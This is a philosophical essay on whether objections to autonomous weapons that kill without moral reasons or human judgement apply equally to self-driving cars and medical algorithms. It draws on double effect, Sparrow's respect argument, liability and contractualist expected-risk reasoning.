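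A frightened, poorly informed conscript who wrongly kills someone may be partly excused. Such excuses don't apply to robots, so Eggert concludes that the principles for robot weapons must be considerably stricter than those for human soldiers. A weapon must attack only people who are liable to be killed, while a car must try to minimise harm overall.

The argument about cars is the better of the two. An excuse applies only to someone who has done wrong, so the conscript's excuse does not show that he was held to looser principles. He may have broken the same rule the robot has to follow. The contrast between cars and weapons could also come from applying a single principle to different facts. One such principle would be never to harm people who are not liable, except to prevent much greater harm. In war, this would permit attacks on some people and protect others. On the road, hardly anyone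 is liable, so it would mostly require keeping harm low.

Even if Eggert is right, the divergence does not exempt cars from her objection. It concerns what programmers should make each machine do if we decide to use it, whereas receptiveness bears on whether we should use it.

### Machines have no bad motives either

A weapon that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* that this makes such weapons morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. If only motives mattered, only ideal soldiers, who always act for the right reasons, would be better than the machines. Young adds that even this preference can be challenged, because using machines may preserve human life.

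Two of the original authors have accepted much of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins grant that the objection "cuts both ways" and that its success depends on why most soldiers kill. If most acted from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would be a reason to replace them with machines. The paper then offers a different objection, that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in favour of opponents who can understand the value of a human life. That could explain the aversion to killer robots, but it gives no reason to object to cars, since cyclists have made no such agreement.

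Young's conclusion depends on how we weigh good motives against bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 soldiers in 100 fight for the right reasons and 20 out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines removes the 80 good motives along with the 20 bad ones. This is a gain only if each bad motive matters much more than each good one. Many people would accept that, but it needs an argument, and someone who thinks we owe the enemy an opponent who takes his death seriously will probably disagree.

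Eggert describes a puzzle that should also make us careful about treating the absence of bad motives as an advantage. Part of what is wrong with pushing the man off the footbridge may lie in the pusher, who uses him as a tool. A robot that pushed him would lack that fault. If this made the killing permissible, people could make wrongful killings acceptable by delegating them. Young compares machines with soldiers and need not accept such a strange conclusion, but the puzzle suggests that the absence of a bad motive does not always make an act better.

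In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson (not the Simpson who wrote with Müller) goes further and calls the right-reasons argument unsound. Simpson takes the argument to conclude that using the weapons is impermissible, even if their moral decisions are as good as ours. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also defend a weaker conclusion, that there is a pro tanto reason against using them. Someone could agree that the weapons are sometimes permissible and still think it counts against them that they kill without reasons. To answer that objection, a critic would have to show that such reasons do not matter, or that people already supply them.

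### Whose reasons have to be right?

People do have reasons for what they build and deploy. Dombrovszki argues that responsibility in an army runs up the chain of command, so it may be enough for the commander to give the order with the right intention. On this view, a robot resembles the sociopath by design, because armies want a machine that follows directions exactly. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly describes near-future weapons as inheriting their goals from us.

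Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people's intentions still matter when they act in an official role. We care, for example, why a police officer makes an arrest. But the officer is a person with intentions of her own to assess. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which responds directly to the three philosophers and to Sparrow, denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One argument for this view is that if the machine makes no moral decision of its own, the only reasons to examine are those of the people behind it, and if it does make one, we need to know why it can decide but cannot have reasons.

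Suppose two patients have equal claims to the last ventilator and the hospital tosses a coin. The coin settles who lives without responding to any reason, yet many people would call this fair. The staff had reasons for deciding to toss it. If that is enough to make the coin toss fair, it should also be enough for a liver-allocation formula that a committee chose for good reasons.

A defender of the right-reasons argument can answer that the coin resolves no moral question, because the staff have already judged the two claims equal. Sending a weapon to search a town leaves many questions open, such as whether a man crawling towards a rifle is wounded or still fighting, and how much danger to his neighbours would be acceptable. No commander answered these beforehand. If moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, no commander could have answered them all, so the argument about rules supports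 the argument about reasons.

This answer is plausible, but it narrows the position. The objection would apply only where people have left moral questions for the machine to settle. It would be strong for a weapon in a crowded town and weak for a published formula, and it would grow stronger if a hospital replaced the formula with a system that had learned its own way of weighing patients. Its strength would also depend on what people do without the machine. A driver who swerves in half a second is acting on reflex, so a car that takes over at that moment does not replace anyone's moral reasoning.

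### Do current models respond to moral reasons?

Eggert limits her claims to systems built for specific tasks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also had in mind narrow machines, ones that could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for a person in conversation. Today a single language model can do all three. Developers train such models partly on written explanations of values, and the models reason about ethical cases in words.

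Machine learning undermines the premise that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify it. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that programmers don't have to write down moral principles, because a machine can infer its own from large sets of examples. Language models learn in roughly this way. McDowell was writing about rules that a person could state and apply mechanically. A trained model could also be called a code, since it consists of numbers and instructions for combining them, but nobody can read its billions of numbers as rules of that kind. If "codify" is broadened to include such models, McDowell's argument no longer shows that moral judgement cannot be codified.

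Learning from examples does not guarantee good judgement. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) lists three difficulties for any machine that has to follow the laws of war: the rules are of many kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about everything one knows. Language models handle the last two much better than older software did. The paper presents all three as a research agenda, which suggests they are problems engineers might solve rather than a permanent barrier.

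It is harder to say whether the models act for moral reasons. A model asked whether a driver in a hurry should run over a cardboard box will change its advice if told that a child may be hiding inside, and it will mention the child. On an undemanding view, responding to a reason just means reliably acting differently when the reason is present, across many cases. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would also have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly, because they will sometimes make mistakes. A model that understands a complaint and corrects itself has at least part of that ability.

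The more demanding view holds that none of this is enough. Skerker and colleagues think acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly called algorithms "moral zombies" in 2021, on the grounds that they feel nothing. Fluent moral talk does not refute this, since a sociopath can also talk fluently about morality. A model's explanation may also differ from what produced its answer. A good check would be to vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and see whether the answer stays the same.

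Some psychologists think psychopaths cannot grasp moral reasons, while others think they recognise these reasons perfectly well but are not moved by them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser assume the first view. The distinction matters for machines because language models make it difficult to say that machines cannot pick out morally relevant facts or reason about them, which are two of Eggert's three parts of receptiveness. Whether machines can have the third part, caring, is still an open question. If caring means reliably acting on moral considerations, even when nobody is checking, researchers can test for it and the objection becomes contingent. If it means feeling something, behaviour alone may never show whether machines care, and the objection remains one of principle but depends on a disputed theory of the mind.

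Progress on this point might not help the machines in the original comparison. A chatbot that discusses patients sensitively does not make a transplant formula care about them, and a missile defence may not need a language model. If engineers did build a weapon with a moral sense like ours, using it would raise a new objection. Some philosophers think it would be cruel to create a being that can value things as we do and then send it to kill and be killed.

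### What the position costs

Anyone who holds this view without exceptions has to accept the deaths that machines would prevent by making better decisions than people. If self-driving cars halved the million or so deaths that human drivers cause each year, rejecting them would mean about half a million avoidable deaths a year.

Strawser himself has argued for taking a similar drawback in war seriously. According to the Blog of the APA, he defended remotely piloted drones in 2010 with a principle of unnecessary risk. Roughly, a commander should not expose soldiers to lethal danger when a safer means would achieve the same just goal equally well. In their joint paper, the three philosophers say that a parallel argument supports a duty to use autonomous weapons, and that they find such arguments compelling.

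The pro tanto version avoids the worst of these consequences, but its defenders should say how strong the objection is. Suppose one machine kills 95 people where humans would kill 100, and another kills 50. A critic might reject the first and accept the second. She would then accept five extra deaths, but not fifty, to have the decision made by someone who understands it. Her position is consistent, but the five could reasonably ask what they gained from being killed by someone who understood. Eggert considers a related conflict between reducing harm and being able to make amends for it afterwards, and says that preventing violations of people's rights should be the ultimate concern. If that also holds for receptiveness, her objection would matter most where people and machines do about equally well, and would rarely justify keeping humans in charge where machines are much safer.

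## The view that intentional killing is what matters

People who object to autonomous weapons but not to self-driving cars can point out that armies use weapons to kill people intentionally, whereas carmakers want their cars to kill no one. Unlike the right-reasons argument, this objection doesn't apply to cars in the first place.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) defines a weapon as something designed to inflict harm. By this definition, a butter knife is not a weapon, even though it can be used to stab someone. The difference in purpose also shows in how a self-driving car and an autonomous weapon respond to a person in danger. The car's software tries to miss a cyclist who moves left, while the weapon turns to follow a soldier who runs left. Better software makes the cyclist safer and the soldier easier to kill. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the general point in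 1986 that people who aim at harm must keep adjusting what they do to make sure it happens, but people who merely foresee harm need not.

### Double effect, condition by condition

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from medieval Catholic thought, is a test of when people may cause harm they foresee but do not intend. Leveringhaus sets out the version in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which shaped modern just war theory. Walzer wrote its five conditions for attacks that endanger civilians, but we can try applying them to other cases.

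The table applies them to two invented cases. An autonomous weapon shoots a soldier who is defending a hill, so that its army can capture the hill. A car swerves to avoid three pedestrians and hits a cyclist.

| Condition | The soldier on the hill | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends the harm | Not met: the commander sent the weapon to shoot soldiers like him | Met: the designers programmed the car to avoid collisions |
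| The harm is only a foreseen side effect | Not met | Met: the designers knew that some swerves would hit someone |
| The harm is not a means to the good result | Not met: the army takes the hill by shooting him | Met: the pedestrians would be just as safe if the cyclist escaped |
| The harm is not excessive compared with the good result | Depends on how much the hill matters | Met, if the car would otherwise have killed all three |
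| Those responsible take due care to limit the harm | Depends, for example, on whether the weapon lets him surrender | Depends on whether the car braked first and how well its makers tested it |

Leveringhaus illustrates the third condition with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some nearby civilians will die. If all the civilians escaped, Tom's plan would still work but Tim's would fail. A follower of Kant would add that Tim, unlike Tom, treats the civilians as tools.

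The weapon gets the soldier out of the way by shooting him, so serious injury is the commander's means even if she does not need him dead and would be content if he fell asleep. Hitting the cyclist, by contrast, serves no purpose. But if a car with failing brakes rammed a motorcyclist to slow itself down, the collision would be a means, and the doctrine's third condition would rule it out.

Shooting the soldier fails three of the conditions, but that does not necessarily make it wrong. The doctrine protects people who have a right not to be attacked, and on the traditional view soldiers in war have lost that right. Double effect therefore clearly distinguishes the weapon from the car, but it does not show that using the weapon is wrong.

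### Purpose and frequency

Dombrovszki is not persuaded by the two grounds on which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser tried to exempt cars, namely that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal choices.

Dombrovszki argues that only accidental killings of civilians should count towards how often weapons kill, because soldiers are legitimate targets. The difference in frequency between weapons and cars then becomes small, and anyone who relies on it should say how many lethal decisions a machine may make in its lifetime. The demand for a number is fair, but soldiers should count too. Shooting a legitimate target is still a decision about whether someone lives, and the three philosophers objected to machines making such decisions without moral reasons. Frequency is a poor explanation for the objection anyway, since a weapon that hardly ever fired would be no less objectionable.

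Dombrovszki takes purpose more seriously, calling it a difference in kind and probably the real source of people's hostility to autonomous weapons. But a state defending itself is allowed to use weapons, and it might choose autonomous ones to protect civilians and end the war sooner. If the war is unjust, the state's attacks are illegitimate whatever weapon it uses.

This reply is mistaken because the commander's goal differs from her means. She may want peace as sincerely as a carmaker wants safe roads, but unlike the carmaker, she pursues her goal by killing people. The difference in purpose is therefore real, but Dombrovszki is right that it is not enough by itself to condemn autonomous weapons, because soldiers with rifles also kill intentionally.

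### Whose intention counts?

Guided missiles raise the same problem more clearly. Suppose an officer fires one at an enemy barracks, intending to kill the soldiers inside. The next day she sends an autonomous weapon into a valley, intending to kill the soldiers there. Both attacks differ from anything a carmaker does because she intends to kill, so if only the second is wrong, something other than her intention must explain why.

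Perhaps someone else's intention matters. The machine probably has no intentions, at least if intending requires beliefs and desires. Its designers meant to build something that kills, but so did the missile's designers. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the weapon only carries out conditional orders its designers gave it in advance, so they are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with those who invented it. Otherwise, soldiers under attack from an aircraft might be entitled to kill a retired engineer who worked on it thirty years ago.

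That leaves the commander, who does not know whom the autonomous weapon will kill. But as Sparrow points out in *Robots and respect*, an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. In one way the autonomous weapon matches the commander's intention more closely than the missile does. She wants to kill her targets because they are soldiers. The missile will also kill a doctor visiting the barracks, whereas an autonomous weapon that works properly will not.

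Intention alone therefore separates weapons from cars without explaining what is wrong with autonomy. Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing part.

### Sparrow on respect between enemies

Sparrow begins from a 1972 essay in which Nagel held that whatever we do to people intentionally, we must do to them as persons, even in war. On Sparrow's reading, a soldier who checks whether someone is a fighter or a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine does the checking, this relation between two people is missing, and in a sense nobody decides whether the target should die.

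Sparrow accepts that this holds only if the robot is the killer. If it is just a tool, the commander may respect the people she kills as much as the officer with the cruise missile does. Sparrow suspects that a very complex machine would interfere with the relation between the commander and the people she kills, but he grants that some early autonomous weapons will probably have no agency and will simply transmit their commanders' intentions.

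Sparrow's case against those weapons relies on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as mutilation varies between times and places much more than the duty to treat the dead with respect does. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for that person's life, and he cites a survey that found strong hostility to the idea. He concludes that the weapons are evil in themselves, like poison gas, and that states should ban them. He admits that this case is much weaker than many critics would like, because its account of respect is "essentially conventional".

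In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), Sparrow accepts that people may one day see nothing disrespectful in being killed by a robot. He wants states to act while the feeling that it is disrespectful is still common. His objection is an in-principle one, because it would remain even if the weapons performed perfectly, but unusually, it could also disappear if public feeling changed.

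In a reply also titled *Robots and respect*, Jenkins and Purves call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker and colleagues add that poison gas and napalm cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon does not have to do. They also read Nagel differently. They take him to be concerned with why someone is attacked. It is respectful to target a man because he became a soldier, but not because of his ethnicity or because he was standing in a certain street. A machine that reliably identified soldiers would meet that requirement. Its attacks might even be more respectful than a human's if it was better at detecting surrender.

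The comparison with corpses also has a weakness, because soldiers who mutilate the dead usually mean to degrade them, while a commander may send a robot only because it is accurate or protects her own troops. If the disrespect lies entirely in how other people see her choice, Sparrow comes close to using the public's verdict on the weapons as the reason for that verdict, which a consistency test does not allow. He could reply that rude gestures are also rude because people take them to be, and that someone who knows this and makes one anyway has done something wrong.

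That reply is reasonable, but we do not usually let people die to avoid being rude. Sparrow's argument requires disrespect far more serious than rudeness. In a note to his reply to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he says that using a weapon that is evil in itself would be a moral tragedy even if it saved lives. A convention that could disappear within a generation seems too weak to support that claim.

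### Sparrow on driverless cars

Sparrow is a good test case for consistency because he has also defended driverless cars. He and Mark Howard did so in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), which they attached to a submission from Monash University (2018) to Australia's National Transport Commission. They argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, though the cars only have to cause fewer deaths, not be perfect. Once the cars put other people at less risk than human drivers do, they argue, governments should make it illegal for people to drive, because anyone who drove would be endangering others unnecessarily, as drunk drivers do.

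Sparrow and Howard note that this could sacrifice some people's safety for the sake of others. A small number of young or reckless drivers cause most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Careful people who switched to it would face slightly more risk, while others would benefit. Someone influenced by Kant might want to wait until the cars were safer than most drivers, or even than the best ones. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close that gap quickly. They also think governments should be inclined to reason about public health as utilitarians, who judge a policy by its total benefits and harms.

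Sparrow reasons differently about weapons. In *Robots and respect*, he says that soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others usually kill three. In the interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he responds to the argument that the weapons would save lives with the example of an army that firebombs a kindergarten to shorten a war. He says we should refuse to do that even if it would save lives overall.

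Sparrow can consistently support banning autonomous weapons and requiring driverless cars, because the principle he defends concerns respect for people whom we kill intentionally, and carmakers do not kill anyone intentionally. He would be inconsistent if he believed that computers should never decide who lives or dies. In the interview he describes such decisions by weapons as a widely feared and horrific future, but the paper on cars accepts that in some crashes "the computer must decide who lives or dies".

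Sparrow's treatment of civilians is harder to reconcile with this view. A commander whose weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter did not want that person dead, any more than a carmaker wants cyclists dead. Yet Sparrow suggests that the standard for protecting civilians in war might be perfection, while a car only has to do better than human drivers. His reason is that soldiers have the power and the freedom not to attack civilians, so we can reasonably expect them never to do it. But drivers are equally free not to drive drunk or speed, and he compares cars with how people actually drive. He could answer that the weapon aims at the civilian, even if by mistake, whereas the car does not aim at the cyclist. It isn't obvious why that difference should matter so much when both deaths happened because a machine misinterpreted its sensor data.

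Sparrow's claims about responsibility are also in tension. In 2007 he argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for what a learning weapon did. In 2017 he and Howard held the engineers who write a car's software responsible, "ethically if not legally", for every accident their cars are involved in. The two claims are consistent if the weapons he imagined in 2007 were far more independent than any car. By 2016 he had moved toward this view, writing that his earlier argument probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy. If so, the argument does not apply to weapons that are no more independent than cars.

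### What soldiers give up, and to whom

Skerker and colleagues try to explain the disrespect by rights rather than public feeling. They start from a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. For example, a tourist must obey a foreign police officer, who does not wrong her by arresting her according to the rules. In war, they argue, the same duty requires soldiers to give up their right not to be attacked by enemies who follow the rules of war and serve a reasonably just state. Both armies benefit, because each can then defend its people. Soldiers do not give up the right completely, because then anyone could kill them.

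They give it up only to those who can have duties themselves. Skerker and colleagues think this excludes machines, because something that cannot fear death or care about its own plans cannot grasp what another person's life means to that person. A commander therefore cannot pass her permission to kill on to a machine. They compare her to an accountant, who may see a client's financial papers with the client's permission but may not send them to another firm. A soldier who fires a rifle or a long-range missile still chooses the target himself, which would explain why the missile is acceptable and the autonomous weapon is not. On this view, everyone an autonomous weapon attacks is an illegitimate target, however carefully the weapon follows the rules.

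One objection is that any weapon able to follow the rules of war must understand moral reasons, so soldiers can give up their rights to it after all. A weapon too simple to follow the rules is a mere tool, and the commander who uses it has not handed the killing over to anyone. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. But they think a machine could follow the rules as well as people do without understanding them, because it would make fewer errors of perception and timing. Such a machine could choose targets without being able to have duties.

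That is a good answer to the dilemma, but the comparison with the accountant is less convincing. The client objects because strangers at the other firm will see her papers. She would have no such complaint if the accountant put her figures into a program on his own computer, although a program cannot have duties either. By calling the use of an autonomous weapon "outsourcing", Skerker and colleagues assume that it is more like hiring the other firm than like using the program, which they need to show.

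Their account may also extend further than they intend. They say that civilians, too, accept danger from nearby attacks only when those who weigh that danger can have duties. The harm to these civilians is foreseen, like the harm cars do. Road users also accept some danger from each other's driving in return for being allowed to drive themselves. By the same reasoning, they have accepted danger from drivers but not from cars without drivers. One could reply that the car's maker or owner imposes the danger and can have duties. But the same reply would then apply to autonomous weapons, because the commander who sends one out can have duties too.

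Skerker and colleagues mainly aim to explain why so many people find the weapons grotesque. They do not say whether their objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save, and they leave aside the argument that conscripts, who never chose to be soldiers, have given up the same right.

### Dignity

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". One explanation is that such machines violate their victims' dignity, because something that cannot understand death should not decide who dies.

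Leveringhaus gives the best reply to this by dividing the decision in two. A programmer decides that the weapon should kill enemy soldiers. The machine decides only which of them to attack, and Leveringhaus doubts that this smaller choice violates anyone's dignity. When someone fires a mortar towards enemy positions, which soldiers die depends on where they happen to be. If firing the mortar does not violate their dignity, it is hard to see why the machine's choice would.

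Defenders of the argument can say that the person firing the mortar at least knows what it is to be alive, and may be in danger too. Leveringhaus answers with NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war, when pilots flying at 15,000 feet dropped bombs on coordinates and never saw the people they hit. If dignity requires a killer who has the value of life in mind, these pilots probably violated it too. Someone could accept this and condemn much of modern warfare, but the objection would then no longer be specific to autonomous weapons.

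Leveringhaus still thinks that armies lose the possibility of mercy when they replace soldiers with machines. Soldiers have often held their fire, even when ordered to shoot, because they pitied an enemy they were entitled to kill. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected its target, so nobody can have second thoughts. The victim has no right to mercy, and Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify the loss. But those who want to use the weapons should have to show that the weapons would save that many.

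### Requiring a judgement about each victim

We can combine this idea with intention in the principle that nobody should intentionally kill a person unless someone has judged that this particular person may be killed. The principle covers autonomous weapons but not cars or transplant lists, whose makers do not intend anyone's death. Unlike intention alone, it also explains what is wrong with letting a weapon choose whom to kill. It does not depend on how accurate the weapons are or on what the public finds insulting.

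A case outside war gives the combined principle some independent support. Suppose a woman would be entitled to shoot an intruder who was about to murder her family. Instead of waiting for him, she fixes a shotgun to the front door so that it fires at whoever opens it. Most people would be appalled, mainly because the next person through the door might be a firefighter. Now suppose a camera controls the gun and never makes a mistake about whom she would be entitled to shoot. If we no longer object, we were only worried about errors, but if we still do, the principle may explain why.

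Artillery is a harder case for the principle, because gunners rarely make a judgement about each person they kill. Taken literally, the principle forbids most shelling and all high-altitude bombing. Few critics of autonomous weapons want to forbid so much, so they might require only a judgement about a particular group of people at a particular place and time. This weaker requirement would allow the missile attack on the barracks, but it would also allow a commander to send an autonomous weapon against a column of troops he had just watched on a screen. It would rule out only weapons that search a large area or wait for a long time, which is a much narrower objection than the principle's supporters wanted.

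An army might also satisfy the principle in name only. At the reported rate of 80 approved targets an hour, a person has 45 seconds for each. If that is too little time for a real judgement, the principle counts against many attacks in which a human makes the final decision.

Tanks cause a different problem. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy tanks would be just as pleased if the crews climbed out first, so their deaths are arguably a side effect. The principle would then let a machine destroy an occupied tank on its own, but require a human judgement before it shot a single soldier on foot. Leveringhaus expects armies to be most interested in autonomous weapons that attack things machines can recognise easily, such as tanks and submarines, so the principle might not apply to most of the weapons they build. Defenders of the principle can say that blowing up an occupied tank is so close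 to killing the crew that it is absurd to call their deaths a side effect. That seems right, but philosophers have not agreed on how close an act must be to killing for the deaths to count as intended.

The principle is easier to defend as a reason, which can be outweighed, against intentionally killing someone about whom nobody has made a judgement. This reason would also count against shelling and high-altitude bombing, though perhaps less strongly than against autonomous weapons. Someone who holds this version can consistently oppose the weapons and accept the cars. But she has to be more critical of ordinary bombing than most people are, and she cannot say that machines must never kill, since saving enough lives could outweigh her reason.

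### Soldiers may be liable, but cyclists are not

Autonomous weapons look worse than self-driving cars because their killings are intended, but cars may look worse when we consider the victims' rights. Suppose that in one year autonomous weapons kill 100 soldiers who are trying to conquer a neighbouring country, and nobody else. In the same year, self-driving cars kill 100 cyclists. Only the army intended to kill, but the soldiers, unlike the cyclists, had probably forfeited their right not to be killed. Many people would think the cyclists' deaths were worse.

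Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. One judges a killing mainly by the killer's intentions, and the other by whether the victim was liable to be killed. If liability is what matters, a machine's inability to intend or understand anything makes little difference, provided that it attacks only people who are liable. So the view that intentional killing is what matters depends on the first tradition, or at least on the claim that the killer's state of mind still counts when the victim has no right to be spared.

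Its defenders can compare the soldier to a guilty defendant, who has no right to go free but does have a right to a hearing. A soldier who is liable to be killed might similarly be owed a human judgement first. The comparison helps explain how he could still have a complaint about the way he dies. But the laws of war give soldiers nothing like a hearing. An enemy may shell them while they sleep, so defenders would be claiming a protection that armies have never given soldiers.

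If only soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are liable to be killed, those who defend a country against invasion are as innocent as cyclists. An invader who sends autonomous weapons against them intends to kill innocent people. This is worse than anything a carmaker does, but it would be just as bad if the invader used rifles.

Civilians in war are usually not liable, and armies that follow the rules do not intend their deaths. Double effect therefore requires that the harm to them not be excessive and that those responsible take care to limit it, as it does when a car endangers cyclists. Leveringhaus thinks these unintended deaths are a more serious problem than the deaths of enemy soldiers. An autonomous submarine might misclassify a boat full of refugees as a warship, or a robot might learn to treat all children as threats after one throws a rock. A commander who sends such unpredictable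 machines into a populated area is reckless, even if she hopes no civilian will die. A carmaker that tested equally unpredictable software outside a school would be reckless for the same reason.

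## The view that consent, benefit and shared risk explain the difference

Some people think that whether a victim stood to benefit from the machine matters more than what anybody intended. A cyclist killed by a self-driving car may have stood to benefit from such cars, because they reduced her overall risk of being run over, whereas a soldier has nothing to gain from the weapon that an enemy sends to shoot him.

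People who object to autonomous weapons but accept self-driving cars and medical algorithms can point to consent, benefit and shared risk. A passenger in a self-driving car chose to get in, is safer than she would be with a human driver, and uses the same roads as the engineers who wrote the software. Patients join a transplant list hoping for an organ, and members of the committee that wrote the formula for allocating organs may need a liver themselves one day. An enemy soldier never agreed to the weapon, is less safe because of it, and faces a commander who is not at risk from it. The objection is one of principle, because a more accurate weapon would only make the soldier's position worse.

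### The expected-risk argument

In 2013 the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. He found this trade troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, agree that a liberal state may not sacrifice one person's right to life for the benefit of others, however many, but they deny that the cars involve such a sacrifice.

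1. Whether a rule is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision, given what people could then know, and not on how things turn out.
2. A rule that gives someone a lower chance of death is in her interest, provided it costs her nothing else of comparable importance.
3. If a rule is in the interest of every person it affects, we can justify it to each of them, including those who later die under it.
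4. Self-driving cars could give every road user a lower chance of death.
5. If they do, we can justify them to every road user.

For example, someone who has to travel from Egypt to South Africa is wise to fly when flying is much safer than going by boat, even if the plane crashes and a colleague's boat arrives safely. Similarly, a glued-in windscreen occasionally delays rescuers while a driver bleeds to death, but having one was still in that driver's interest.

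The argument requires the new rule to give each person a lower chance of death than the old rule, not just to reduce the total number of deaths.

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and everyone faces the same risk of 10 in 100,000. Self-driving cars reduce everyone's risk to 4 in 100,000, so 400 people die each year. Of these, 300 would have died anyway, but 100 would have lived if people had still been driving. One of the 100 is Marta, a cyclist whom a human driver would have seen but the software misclassified as a reflection on a wet road.

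Marta's family can truthfully say that the cars killed her. But when the country adopted them, she had a 7 in 100,000 chance each year of being saved by them and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by them when she would otherwise have lived. Nobody could have known then whether either would happen to her, so if she had cared only about her own survival, she would have chosen the cars.

Now suppose the cars are bad at detecting bicycles. The risk to the country's one million cyclists rises to 13 in 100,000, while everyone else's falls to 3 in 100,000. The total is still 400 deaths, 130 of them cyclists, but the argument no longer works because the cyclists would have been safer with human drivers. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this limit. They say there could be a major ethical problem with the cars if the risk to an identifiable group was bound to rise.

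Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) applied similar reasoning to crashes. It held that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if this reduced every road user's risk equally, because the programming would then have been in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later sacrificed. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2006 against sacrificing innocent people to save others, in a case about shooting down hijacked planes. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the commission member Christoph Lütge explains that the people on such a plane, unlike a car's future victims, are identifiable. The commission nevertheless refused to conclude that lives may be offset against each other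 in an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with its argument.

### When should we ask whether people could object?

The expected-risk argument fits well with contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a million people's headaches can't add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge objections by the risk each person faces beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the harm somebody will end up suffering (*ex post*).

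Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed. A third is certain to save 999,000 children and to fail for 1,000 others, whose names we know. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first because it gives each child better prospects. He ranks the third last, although it leads to about as many deaths as the second, because we could not tell those 1,000 children that we had chosen what was best for them. A car whose sensors always missed people in a certain kind of wheelchair would be objectionable for the same reason.

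Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of very thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which will crack and disfigure the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. Frick's view therefore favours killing whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger finds it incredible that making the boxes opaque could make this right.

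This objection is strong against schemes that risk lives for convenience, but weaker against safer cars. The villain chooses between one death and some much smaller injuries, whereas people will die on the roads whether or not a country adopts the cars. Even in hindsight, Marta's complaint is no stronger than the complaint of someone a human driver would have killed. Defenders of the expected-risk argument should still require carmakers to find out who is likely to be worse off. Otherwise a company could keep its estimates of everyone's risk equal by not testing its sensors on wheelchairs.

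### The pedestrian who never agreed

Pedestrians have not meaningfully consented to self-driving cars, since most cannot avoid roads. The view can explain this case only by relying on benefit instead of consent.

The appeal to consent, benefit and shared risk also depends on what self-driving cars are compared with. Simpson and Müller imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only Toads own, while Rats, Badgers and Moles walk. The walkers did not agree to the danger and gain nothing from it. If the Toads switched to self-driving cars, every walker would be safer, but a Mole could reply that he was safer still before there were any cars. Existing traffic is the sensible comparison if the only question is who should drive, but it leaves open whether the Moles had a fair complaint about the traffic in the first place.

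Some people do not benefit, whichever comparison is used. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury. Flying only adds to their risk, so a rule against raising anyone's risk would ground the planes, which few people would accept. The view therefore has to change to allow a large benefit to some to justify a tiny risk to others, if those who create the risk take proper care.

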